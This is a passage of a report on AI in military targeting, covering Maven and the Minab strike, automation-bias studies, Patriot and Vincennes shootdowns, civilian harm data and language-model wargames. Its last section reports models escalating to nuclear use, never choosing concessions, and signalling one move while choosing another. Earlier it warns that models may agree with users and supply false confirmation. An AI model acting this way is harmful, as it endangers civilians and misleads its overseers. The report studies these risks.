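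The effect of removing AI is harder to assess, because removing it could mean two things. The first is that Central Command would have attacked the same targets on the same day, but without Maven. Planners would have used the same database, and lawyers would have approved the target based on the same false classification. A similar error happened long before Maven existed, when the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, reportedly because of an outdated map. Without Maven, staff would have spent longer on the list and could not have assumed that a program was checking it, so someone might have noticed the error. It seems more likely that nobody would have, since many earlier reviews had missed it or failed to correct it.

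But without Maven, Central Command probably could not have attacked the same targets on the same day. If CSIS is right that Maven made a tenfold increase possible, Central Command could have attacked only about 100 that day, and planners might have left Minab for later, although the high priority of the IRGC's navy counts against this. A delay could have saved lives even if nobody found the mistake. The missiles hit during lessons on the first morning of the war, and after the first impact the principal was already phoning parents to collect their children, so the building might have been empty a day or two later.

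A slower campaign would have had this same advantage, and would also have given people time to check. American doctrine includes an optional step called target vetting, which tests the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. According to The Decoder, it is unclear whether Central Command used it. One former senior intelligence official thought it unthinkable to skip it for the opening day of a new campaign. Analysts had years without a deadline to fix the record and didn't, so time alone was not enough. CNN's report about the ignored warnings is the better argument for a slower campaign. If commanders set those warnings aside because they were in a hurry, someone would probably have acted on them given more time, but might still not have checked this particular building.

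The officials were unsure whether a civilian-harm review would have raised doubts about the site, but there is reason to be more optimistic. Such a review includes mapping the civilian surroundings of a target and assessing who is likely to be there. A reviewer looking at a base with a playground beside it would have been searching for the evidence that other analysts overlooked, much of which was online.

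The size of the team would also have mattered. If each review took an hour, which is only a guess, ten people could have covered 1,000 targets in two and a half working weeks, while one person would have needed about six months. Fixed targets like Minab are on target lists long before a war, so a team of ten could plausibly have reviewed them in advance if commanders had let it take part. Apart from correcting the record, such a review is probably the change most likely to have kept the school off the list.

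### In which sense was AI a cause?

AI was not a direct cause of the strike, because free human decisions came between the software and the deaths. People set the pace, approved the target and created the coordinates that the missiles flew to. CNN's sources describe commanders who had been warned and decided to continue, which implies that they could have stopped. This counts against the objection, which Khlaaf makes about decision-support systems in general, that approval under such pressure is a formality. The staff who trusted Maven were also less like a driver misled by the railway signal that wrongly shows green than like one who sees no red light and carries on, without realising that the junction has no signal.

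It is unclear whether the school would have been hit without AI. If an attack of that size was possible on the first morning only because of Maven, the children might have lived without it. But they would probably have died anyway if planners would have put the site on even a much shorter target list, and no public evidence shows where it ranked.

Maven more likely than not contributed to the strike, and it could have done so through speed or through misplaced trust. The role of speed is better documented, because the number of targets is public and officials have described how preparation shrank from hours to minutes. The administration demanded that speed, and Maven made it achievable. The evidence for misplaced trust is thin. Anonymous officials said that "some" personnel expected Maven to catch stale intelligence, but not whether those people ever handled the Minab file.

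Even then, it is safer to say that Maven contributed than that AI did, because much of the time saved could have come from putting the data together on one screen, which doesn't require AI. Military Times reports that Claude ranked targets and drafted legal justifications for strikes. Nobody has publicly confirmed that it drafted one for Minab, but if it did, the draft would have been based on the same false classification that everyone else used. The Pentagon's report could resolve most of these questions if the investigators established who looked at the Minab entry, for how long, and what Maven showed them.

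## Do the people who approve targets catch the machine's mistakes?

People who approve targets can trust the software too much or too little. Too much trust is called automation bias. It can lead a person to act on bad output, such as a false label on a drone image (an error of commission), or to do nothing because the software didn't flag a problem (an error of omission). Some staff at Central Command made the second kind of error if they relied on Maven to flag stale intelligence.

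Algorithm aversion is the tendency to trust a machine too little, rejecting its output even when it is more reliable than one's own judgment. It gets less attention than too much trust does, and Kahn and colleagues link this to a general habit of blaming people less for harmful inaction than for harmful action. But an analyst who dismisses a correct warning that a building is a school can do as much damage as one who accepts a false report that it is a barracks.

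Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. This is probably because people learn from experience how much checking is worth the effort. Suppose an analyst reviews 50 recommendations a day. If 10 per cent are wrong, there are five mistakes to find every day, and the analyst gets used to looking for them. If 0.2 per cent are wrong, there is only about one mistake in 500 recommendations, or ten working days. The more accurate program may still lead to fewer wrong strikes, but the analyst's checking is not an independent safeguard, because greater accuracy tends to make the analyst less vigilant.

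### Two experiments

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to tell their own country's military aircraft from an adversary's by features such as wing and tail shape. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had 10 or 7 seconds to identify each of ten aircraft, with some features partly or completely hidden. In most rounds, a supposed teammate then recommended an answer, and participants could change theirs. The experimenters randomly varied whether the teammate was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether its recommendation was correct.

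People changed their answer 23 per cent of the time. When the advice came from an AI, the rate was 20 per cent among those with the least background in AI, 25 per cent among those with a moderate amount, and 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think this is because a little knowledge makes people overconfident about what AI can do.

These figures measure reliance on advice, which is not always a mistake. The advice was right in about half the rounds, so switching sometimes corrected an error. Participants also had reason to doubt their own judgment, since they averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five in the practice rounds, and guessing would have produced 2.5.

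In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. The cadets changed their answers less often. The paper's summary statistics show rates of 14 per cent for the cadets and 23 per cent for the comparison group, but its text gives 6.5 and 11.6 per cent, and the difference is not explained.

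To measure how often people accepted bad advice, the researchers looked only at the easier rounds, in which anyone could check the AI's answer against the picture.

| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---:|---:|
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 52% | 77% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice, as a share of all these rounds | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Switched to a wrong answer when the AI was wrong (adjusted estimate) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
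| Did not switch when the AI was right, as a share of all these rounds | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The 9.0 and 3.9 per cent figures understate how often the AI's mistakes misled people, because they include rounds in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. When it was wrong, it misled roughly one in five or six members of the public and one in twelve cadets. The adjusted estimates allow for differences in practice scores, so the cadets' greater skill at the task does not seem to explain the gap.

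Kahn and colleagues also conclude that both groups rejected good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice, but this is doubtful. They say they analysed rounds in which the AI contradicted a person's first answer, but the number of rounds they report for each group almost exactly matches the number of easier rounds in which the AI gave any advice. If they did count all those rounds, a cadet who identified the aircraft correctly, saw the AI agree and kept the answer would be recorded as having rejected correct advice. The 45 per cent figure would then greatly overstate algorithm aversion. The finding that cadets were better at resisting wrong advice would still hold.

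West Point's training, which covers both AI and decision-making under pressure, may explain that advantage, but Kahn and colleagues acknowledge they cannot prove this. The public answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI tools were far more familiar. Fewer than half of the cadets the course director invited completed the survey.

Both experiments had a time limit, but nobody was in danger, tired, or working a long shift. They also left out two features of real targeting work that probably make automation bias worse. People gave their own answer before they saw the AI's, whereas an analyst using Maven starts with a yellow box already drawn around the object. The AI was also wrong half the time, so an attentive person had many chances to become suspicious of it. Neither experiment could detect errors of omission, because people could correct an answer only after receiving a recommendation.

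Kahn and colleagues describe their results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. They cite research by Paul Lushenko and Robert Sparrow, which found that some military groups trust AI in theory but take a conservative view of how to use and oversee it. That research is evidence about attitudes, and an officer with cautious views might still approve a bad recommendation when tired.

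### The Patriot shootings

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three airmen. In automatic mode, the Patriot fires at aircraft and missiles unless someone stops it, which makes it closer to an autonomous weapon than to decision-support software. Its crews also have far less time to decide than an analyst reviewing a list of buildings to strike.

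The first aircraft was a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait. The Patriot's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and a symbol on the Patriot crew's screen showed it coming straight at them. The Tornado's identification equipment should have answered the Patriot's electronic query and marked the aircraft as friendly, but it had a fault that the Tornado's crew did not know about. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and fired.

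The summary of the British inquiry, the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), lists several reasons why the crew did not catch the error. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered models from around the world, though they could have been limited to the threat from Iraq. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and had a poor picture of the airspace. The Army had trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and the training did not focus on recognising false alarms. The inquiry found that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

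Commanders then tried to add a human check by keeping the system in automatic mode but putting the launchers on standby, so that it could not fire until someone had taken a second look. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who later studied the shootings, describes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) how this failed. Electromagnetic interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile, and the officer in charge at battalion level ordered the launchers brought to ready. The officer wanted only to prepare, but in automatic mode a ready launcher fires by itself. The interceptor found no missile, locked on to a nearby American F/A-18 and destroyed it. The officer either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure.

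These two engagements were 18 per cent of the 11 that American Patriot units made in the war. The error rate was tiny relative to the number of friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted 41,000 coalition flights and nine enemy missiles that threatened areas under Patriot protection, a ratio of more than 4,000 to one. With so many friendly aircraft in view of some 60 batteries, even a very rare misclassification was likely to happen eventually. The same base-rate problem fills a list of suspected fighters with civilians. The board also credits the Patriots with eight certain interceptions and one probable one, and none of the nine missiles did any damage.

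Operational tests had already shown that the Patriot's software could mistake one kind of target for another, but Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, found that this information was never added to the crews' training or procedures. After the Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War, the Army also used less experienced crews and gave them less training. In an unpublished 1992 paper, Hawley had warned about relying too much on automatic mode.

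Many crew members would probably have struggled even with better training. The general who asked for Hawley's study described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." People are bad at watching a system that almost always works, and once they stop controlling it directly, they need time to understand what is happening before they can intervene. The Army has since taught crews to question the Patriot's classifications. But Hawley reported in 2017 that training was not much longer than before, and that similar errors still occurred in tests when events didn't follow the script.

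### The airliner and the *Vincennes*

On 3 July 1988, the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf after mistaking it for an F-14 fighter. All 290 people on board died, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*. The ship's Aegis combat system had collected accurate data on the airliner throughout.

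The Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) describes how the crew came to a different conclusion. The *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from an airfield that military aircraft also used. A crew member checking the airliner's identification signal picked up a code that the ship's intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s, and announced that the plane was an F-14. The airliner was not transmitting that code. The operator had left the equipment set to the area around the airfield, so the signal may have come from another plane. One officer suggested that the plane might be a commercial flight, but nobody else in the control room challenged the F-14 label.

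When the airliner was between 15 and 12 miles away, another crew member reported that it was losing altitude, as an attacking fighter might. It was actually climbing, and 20 to 30 seconds later, when the captain gave the order to fire, it was above 13,000 feet. Three others on watch also believed that it was descending, though they may not have reached that view independently.

Kahn and colleagues use the case to illustrate algorithm aversion. In their account, Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected its answer. The official investigation does not support this. According to the investigation, the Navy never advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft and left that to human judgment. The crew did go against correct altitude data, but there is no sign that they distrusted the computer. They seem to have misread the data under stress, after trusting a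 misleading signal from other equipment. Still, the case shows that people can make a fatal error even when the sensors are working well, so adding a human decision does not always make an attack safer.

The misread altitude may not have changed the outcome. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew* reports that the mistaken readings prompted the captain to judge the plane a threat. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reviewing the investigation, thought it unlikely that this error alone had been decisive, since the plane was heading for the ship and had not answered repeated warnings. The chairman had an interest in defending the crew, but the captain did have less than five minutes to decide and was fighting a surface battle at the same time. The chairman also recommended looking at a way for the ship's large display to show whether a contact was ascending or descending,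 which could help crews take in accurate data quickly enough to use it.

### What a reviewer needs

The Pentagon argues that software can make review easier. Stanley (2026) told Congress that Maven's engineers had worked alongside military staff to learn how people make decisions under pressure, and had built tools to "amplify human judgment". This is plausible, because an analyst who no longer has to search eight systems could spend that time examining the evidence. But the figures Stanley gives in support, such as a fourfold increase in users and faster coordination of targeting, do not measure how many errors those users catch.

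A reviewer needs enough time to catch a mistake. The Patriot crew had a minute before firing on the Tornado, which was too short to resolve an ambiguous track. Another minute might have been enough. Air defence crews cannot always wait, though. If dozens of missiles are approaching, a crew that checks each one may die before it finishes, which is why Hawley supports a high degree of automation in that situation. A strike on a building can usually wait because the building won't move, so when its reviewer has only a few minutes, commanders have normally chosen that pace.

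*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that short decision times and automation bias "systematically" turn supervision into rubber-stamping. "Systematically" is too strong for the evidence. Cadets who had only seconds to identify an aircraft still resisted most of the bad advice they received, although in much easier conditions than combat. The Patriot cases show that rubber-stamping can happen when an army also trains people to trust the machine.

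Extra time helps only if the reviewer has something to check the machine's output against. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, imagine a program that flags an unarmed person as a threat. A guard looks at the video, sees no weapon and takes no further action. The guard doesn't need to know how the program works, because the video provides evidence that doesn't depend on the program's label. Someone reviewing a score based on phone records may have no such separate evidence. Rereading those records would confirm that the person changed phones often, but not that the person is a fighter.

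A second approval may add little if both officers look at the same database entry. Repeated reviews failed to correct the Minab record, although better evidence was available in a separate tool and on the school's own website. An explanation from the software cannot replace outside evidence either. Kahn and colleagues cite research which found that the most effective designs make people verify an output independently, and that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust.

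Language models make it harder to tell whether a target has been checked independently, because they can write a fluent justification for it from the same faulty record that put it on the list. Their reliability also varies enormously from task to task, according to the defence website War on the Rocks, so an officer who has learned to trust a model's summaries may trust its factual claims too readily. If a model also tended to agree with its users, an officer who already suspected a building would get what looked like independent confirmation.

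A reviewer who finds a problem must also be able to act on it. In September 2026, witnesses at a congressional hearing said that human approval might not ensure control over decisions made with AI. They were concerned about reviewers who lack the time, information or ability to challenge a recommendation (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Formal authority to intervene may not be enough. Patriot crews could stop an engagement, but their organisation rewarded speed and confidence in the system. Kahn and colleagues point out that if an army's procedures tell staff to accept the software's answer more readily than its accuracy warrants, even a perfectly unbiased operator would approve bad targets, and the fault lies with senior decision-makers.

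Finally, reviewers need to find out when they were wrong. Otherwise, every approval looks like a success, including those that killed the wrong people. The Patriot's testers knew about its misclassifications. If its crews had known too, they might have hesitated over a lone "missile" in a sky full of friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board recommended training crews on confusing scenarios with surprises they hadn't been briefed on, which gives them practice at catching errors they would rarely meet in normal work.

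In targeting on land, analysts learn that a strike they recommended was a mistake only if someone investigates who died and tells them. Oliverio reports that an inspector general found the Pentagon's system for tracking civilian harm had lost staff and funding. Analysts may now be approving more targets than ever and, because of those losses, learning less about which were mistakes.

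## Does AI targeting lead to more civilian deaths or fewer?

People kept the Minab school on a target list, and a ship's crew shot down Flight 655 even though the ship had accurate data on it. Supporters of military AI start from human failures like these. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued for years that autonomous weapons could behave better than soldiers, because a machine doesn't panic or want revenge for a dead friend. It also has no life to protect, so it could hold its fire where a frightened soldier would shoot.

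Decision-support systems leave the decision to people, who can still be frightened or vengeful, so the case for them is mainly that they give those people better information. Manson told Hendrix that in Iraq and Afghanistan the United States had enormous firepower but could not always direct it to the right place. Manson said in an interview carried by TechYes that many military operators involved in Maven wanted to save American lives and reduce civilian harm. Software can go through far more images and records than analysts, which is why Albergotti thinks it would probably have spotted the school.

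The supporters' strongest argument is that refusing a safer tool leads to more deaths, even if nobody is blamed for them. Albergotti compares the debate to the one over self-driving cars, which by Albergotti's account have far fewer fatal accidents than human drivers. Uber still closed its whole programme after one. If armies gave up AI after a scandal in the same way, they would go back to methods that also kill civilians by mistake. The harm would be hard to see, because nobody investigates a strike that software could have prevented.

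It depends on the tool being safer, though. Car companies can count crashes per mile, but no army has published a comparable figure for AI targeting. The Pentagon's 2024 figures, in which Maven did worse than human analysts, do not measure deaths. Targeting software can also greatly increase the number of strikes, whereas a self-driving car mostly makes trips that a person would have driven anyway.

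### Harm per strike and total harm

The number of civilians killed in an air campaign is the number of strikes multiplied by the average number of civilians killed per strike. Suppose an air force carries out 100 strikes that kill an average of 0.4 civilians each, or 40 in total. It then adopts software that halves the average to 0.2 but lets it carry out 300 strikes. The total rises by 50%, to 60. Civilian deaths can rise in this way even if the software never picks a wrong target, because strikes on military targets also kill bystanders.

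The effect of the extra strikes on the death toll depends on what would have happened without the software. If the air force had 300 rocket launchers to destroy in any case, the software only lets it finish sooner, and the safer strikes save lives. Air strikes also save lives if they replace shelling or a ground assault that would have killed more people. But if commanders would have stopped at 100 because they had run out of targets, the other 200 strikes add to the toll. The argument that faster targeting shortens wars is strongest when the number of targets is fixed. Gaza looks more like the case in which commanders would have run out of targets, judging by Kohavi's account of how much Gospel increased the supply. Albergotti, who thinks automation may prove safer on average, accepts that in the worst case a larger volume of strikes could mean "deadly errors at scale".

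### Somalia before and after Maven

In November 2026 Airwars and the American news site The Intercept published a study of what happened when Maven was first used in war. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examines alleged American strikes in Somalia, where Maven's computer vision arrived at Baledogle airbase in December 2017. The figures below cover the two years on either side of that date. They come from a summary of the analysis, Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), except for deaths per strike, which are calculated from the other rows.

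| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---:|---:|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Share of strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase came from the larger number of strikes. If each strike had stayed as deadly as before, 153 of them would have killed about 60 people. The larger number of strikes therefore accounts for roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and deadlier strikes account for the other 19.

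The rise in harm per strike could be due to chance. One in seven of 64 strikes is about nine, and one in five of 153 is about 31. If the underlying risk had not changed, a gap that large would appear by chance more than a quarter of the time, assuming for simplicity that strikes are independent. Airwars' counts have also changed. The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* (2020) gave Airwars' minimum as 71 civilians killed in Somalia since 2007. The newer minimum for these four years alone is 104, so Airwars has presumably added cases or changed which reports it accepts.

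A bigger problem is that the rules for strikes changed in the same year. In March 2017 President Trump signed a directive that made parts of Somalia an area of "active hostilities". For most of the Obama years, American forces could target suspected members of the militant group al-Shabaab only if they judged them a threat to the United States. Under the directive they could kill anyone they deemed a member, according to The Nation's *Inside the Secretive US Air Campaign In Somalia*. The administration also loosened a requirement of near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed, and it let lower-ranking officers approve strikes. The analysis lists these changes, Bot Mutiny reports, along with greater use of private contractors. It also describes isolating the role of AI as almost impossible, because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it.

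The directive came nine months before Maven, so the "before" column includes strikes under both strict and loose rules. Comparing only strikes after March 2017 would be fairer but would leave even fewer cases.

Later events in Somalia also suggest that the number of strikes depends more on government policy than on software. The United States carried out only 48 strikes there during Joe Biden's presidency, according to Long War Journal's *US refocuses air campaign in Somalia on Shabaab* (2026), although Maven was by then far more capable than in 2018. In Donald Trump's second term, the United States had carried out at least 207 by July 2026.

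Maven may not have influenced many strikes at first. Manson told Hendrix that analysts in Somalia soon stopped using the first algorithms, and that the system remained "extremely shonky" for years, even after a breakthrough. In unfamiliar terrain, the first models correctly detected less than 30 per cent of objects, and at times less than 10 per cent. They may have done better in Somalia, where the project had collected its first training footage.

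Shabibi correctly concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. However, the looser rules could have hidden a modest benefit in the data. The figures also do not show that Maven led to more civilian deaths.

Manson's reporting gives firmer evidence of who bore the risk of the experiment. The project team went to Somalia partly because a failure there would upset fewer people. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than America's more prominent wars. People in a place like this are the most likely to suffer from the mistakes a new system makes while its users are learning its limits.

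### The vehicle near Barisha

Shabibi also describes a strike during the American special forces raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, in October 2019. Most of the surveillance was trained on his compound, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Maven detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that no human observer had noticed, and the ground commander called in an attack.

The vehicle was carrying a 35-year-old farm worker named Barakat home from an olive press with two friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. The attack killed both friends, and Barakat lost his right arm and some use of his left hand. The US military rejected his claim of harm. After an investigation by the American broadcaster NPR, the military opened a second review but never released the results. Maven's part in the strike became public only in 2026, in Manson's book.

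An accuracy test would count this detection as a success, since there really was a vehicle. But the software could not establish who was in it, so the commander had to decide that in the middle of a raid. If Maven had missed the vehicle too, the three men would probably have got home.

Better detection can increase civilian deaths if people do not also get better at telling who is a threat. It could equally have saved American soldiers if the vehicle had been full of fighters, and the same kind of software can find civilians near a target if someone sets it to look for them. The software's effect on civilians depends partly on what users search for and on what they do when they find something they cannot identify.

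### Two air campaigns in Yemen

The United States has bombed the Houthis, an armed movement that controls much of Yemen, in two recent campaigns. The first, under Biden, lasted from January 2024 to January 2025, and the second, Trump's Operation Rough Rider, from 15 March to 6 May 2025. Airwars counted at least 224 civilians killed in Rough Rider, compared with 258 in all American attacks on Yemen between 2002 and 2024, according to The Guardian's *Trump’s Yemen bombings killed nearly as many civilians as 23 previous years* (2025). A single cruise missile attack in 2009 killed 49 of the 258.

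Two other groups give separate totals for the Biden campaign. The Yemen Data Project, which records air raids in the country, counted 21 civilians killed in that campaign and 238 in Rough Rider. Mwatana for Human Rights, a Yemeni organisation that visited strike sites and interviewed survivors, counted 5 in the Biden campaign and 208 in Rough Rider in its report *Deaths and Human Costs of U.S. Airstrikes on Civilian Populations in Yemen* (2026). The Pentagon has told Congress that Rough Rider killed 153.

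Central Command had Maven during both the Biden campaign in Yemen and Rough Rider, so neither campaign proves that AI makes bombing more careful or more deadly. The command's chief technology officer said in February 2024, a few weeks into the Biden campaign, that Maven had helped identify targets for strikes in Iraq and Syria. Nobody has published how heavily either Yemen campaign relied on it. Unless that reliance changed dramatically, something else must explain most of the tenfold difference between them.

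Airwars attributes the difference to a change in American policy, and there is good evidence for this. Yemen Monitor's *Shocking Report* says that civilian harm in Rough Rider was concentrated in crowded cities such as Sanaa and Saada, whereas under Biden it mostly occurred in less populated parts of western Yemen. Two strikes, on the Ras Isa port and on a detention centre in Saada, caused 152 of the 224 deaths. The military said it had bombed the port to cut off the Houthis' fuel, so it had not misidentified that target, but it may have misidentified the detention centre, which mainly held African migrants. Central Command said it was assessing reports of civilian casualties at the centre, but by June 2025 it had given no explanation.

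American officials also knowingly destroyed a civilian apartment building to kill one man. The Intercept (2025) reports that the national security adviser, Mike Waltz, wrote in a group chat that later became public that they had identified the Houthis' top missile official walking into his girlfriend's building, and that the building had now collapsed. More accurate software would not have saved the neighbours, because the officials had the right target and had accepted the harm to others in the building.

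AI could have contributed to the civilian death toll by speeding up the strikes. Wes Bryant, who used to run civilian harm assessments at the Pentagon, said in Middle East Eye's *'Unprecedented' civilian death toll in Yemen from US air strikes in 2025* (2025) that it was close to impossible to protect civilians as well as in earlier campaigns at such intensity, in dense cities, with few sources on the ground. He does not mention AI there. If Maven helped commanders keep up that pace, it may have added to the death toll without making any single strike less accurate.

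Even the number of strikes is uncertain. The Yemen Data Project counted 339 American strikes in Rough Rider, while the Pentagon said it had hit more than 1,000 targets. Dividing the project's 238 deaths by these numbers gives 0.70 or 0.24 civilians killed per strike. The project also says that Rough Rider involved more strikes than the whole Biden campaign, for which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports 930. These sources are evidently counting different things, perhaps individual bombs or whole attacks. Comparing harm per strike is meaningless unless strikes are defined the same way throughout.

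### Which data would settle it?

To compare strikes with and without AI in the same campaign, researchers would need a record of each strike showing whether software had found, ranked or checked the target, which rules applied, how built-up the area was and how many civilians died. The comparison would still be imperfect because, according to Albergotti, the American military mostly uses AI for unknown or moving targets, which may be riskier to attack than fixed ones. In a fairer test of accuracy, analysts and software would separately assess the same past cases, and researchers would score both against what investigators later established.

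The records would also have to include strikes that people cancelled because of what the software found. Supporters say AI saves lives through these cancellations, but no outside monitor can count the lives saved. Total harm is harder to study, because nobody records how many strikes commanders would have ordered without the software. Comparing units that received the software at different times could give an estimate.

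Outside groups hold much of the evidence about deaths. Airwars draws on local media, official statements and death notices that relatives post online. The military holds the evidence about how it chose the targets, but perhaps not in a usable form. In February 2024 an American strike in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, on the night of the attacks that Central Command's technology chief had linked to Maven. The military accepted that it had killed one civilian and sent the family a letter of condolence. According to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), when reporters asked about AI, a spokesperson first said there was no indication that it had been used in the targeting, and then that the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among those the technology chief had described. Airwars had also read hundreds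 of the military's civilian harm assessments and found none that examined the technology used to choose the target.

Better records are possible. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency already puts a standard label on intelligence products that AI has generated. If the Pentagon carried that label over into its strike records, its investigators could at least separate strikes that used AI-generated intelligence from those that did not. In *Is AI already killing people by accident?*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that nobody will know whether AI is helping or hurting until the military studies collateral damage in this way.

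Long War Journal reports that US Africa Command no longer publishes complete information about its strikes in Somalia, and some of its announcements now omit both the location and any casualty estimate.

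## What do language models advise in simulated crises?

A language model that advises on how to respond to a rival can get the facts right and still recommend something that provokes a war, which is a different failure from a targeting program choosing the wrong target. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) gives the example of an officer at US European Command who enters data on Russian troop movements into a language model and asks for ways to deter an attack. Maven's language models already suggest courses of action to military staff, and Elbaum and Panter say that developers are building similar tools for senior officials.

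Public evidence on what models advise comes from wargames, in which players act as rival governments, and from tests in which a model picks one answer from a list.

### The first experiments

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. In each run, eight copies of one model led eight invented countries through 14 simulated days and chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to a nuclear strike. All five models escalated, even when the simulation began with no invasion or cyberattack. The escalation was often sudden and followed no pattern that the researchers could predict. In rare cases the models used nuclear weapons.

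The most escalatory model was the only one not trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the answers people prefer. In a policy brief, Stanford's AI institute, HAI, treats this as a sign that such training matters, but a single model is thin evidence. According to The Decoder, Jacquelyn Schneider, one of the researchers, said of her team's wargames that "the AI is always playing Curtis LeMay", an American general known for his aggressive views on nuclear weapons.

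Lamparth and colleagues (2024) put 107 national security experts through a fictional crisis between the United States and China and had language models simulate the same teams. The models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts' and changed with the scenario. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, note that this wargame had no nuclear options, so it cannot show whether the experts would have been slower than the models to use nuclear weapons.

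### Payne's nuclear crisis games

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself. That made 21 games and 329 turns. A turn went as follows:

1. Each model assessed the situation, its own judgment and how far it could trust its opponent.
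2. It predicted the opponent's next move.
3. It issued a public signal of what it meant to do.
4. It privately chose an action, which did not have to match the signal. There were 30 options, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities.
5. The program revealed both actions at once and moved territory towards the side that had escalated further.

Payne also built in accidents to imitate miscommunication, technical failure and unauthorised action. Any move at the nuclear level, even an announcement that nuclear weapons were under consideration, had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of jumping one to three steps up the ladder. Only the side that had the accident knew it was an accident. Accidents happened in 86 per cent of the games.

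Each model made 14 appearances, because its game against itself counts twice, once for each side. The table gives the share of those appearances in which it reached each level:

| | Tactical nuclear use or higher | Threat of a strategic strike or higher | Full nuclear war |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

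At least one side crossed the tactical nuclear threshold in 20 of the 21 games. The exception was a 40-turn game between two copies of GPT-5.2, in which neither side did more than talk about nuclear weapons. In Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), Payne describes the models as "sanguine about crossing the nuclear threshold".

The figures for tactical use are probably somewhat too high. Payne counts every move from a limited nuclear strike upwards, but two of the higher moves are only threats. One is to aim at major cities and demand surrender. When Claude chose this threat, one stated reason was that it would add pressure "while staying below actual nuclear use". An accident could also turn a threat into a strike.

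Full nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and the accident rule caused the other two. In one case GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning, one rung below full nuclear war. In the other it had ordered several tactical strikes, "strictly limited to military targets", and an accident moved the order up three rungs.

Eight of the 30 options involved giving something up or proposing a ceasefire, but no model chose any of them in 21 games. The mildest move any model chose was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, in about 7 per cent of cases. After a move at the nuclear level, the opponent scaled back its own actions only a quarter of the time.

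GPT-5.2 appeared to behave very differently when games had a deadline. Without one, it crossed the tactical threshold in one of its six appearances and lost every time it faced another model. With a limit of 12 to 20 turns, it crossed the threshold in all eight of its games and won six. Its opponents were slow to detect the change. In one game, Claude was close to victory on the second-to-last turn and interpreted GPT-5.2's failure to carry out an earlier nuclear threat as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic strike and won.

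The deadline may not explain all of this, because the two sets of games also used different stories. Payne acknowledges that this makes the effects of the deadline and the story hard to separate. The games without a deadline were about alliances and shifting power, while those with a deadline included an imminent nuclear attack and a plot to overthrow the player's government.

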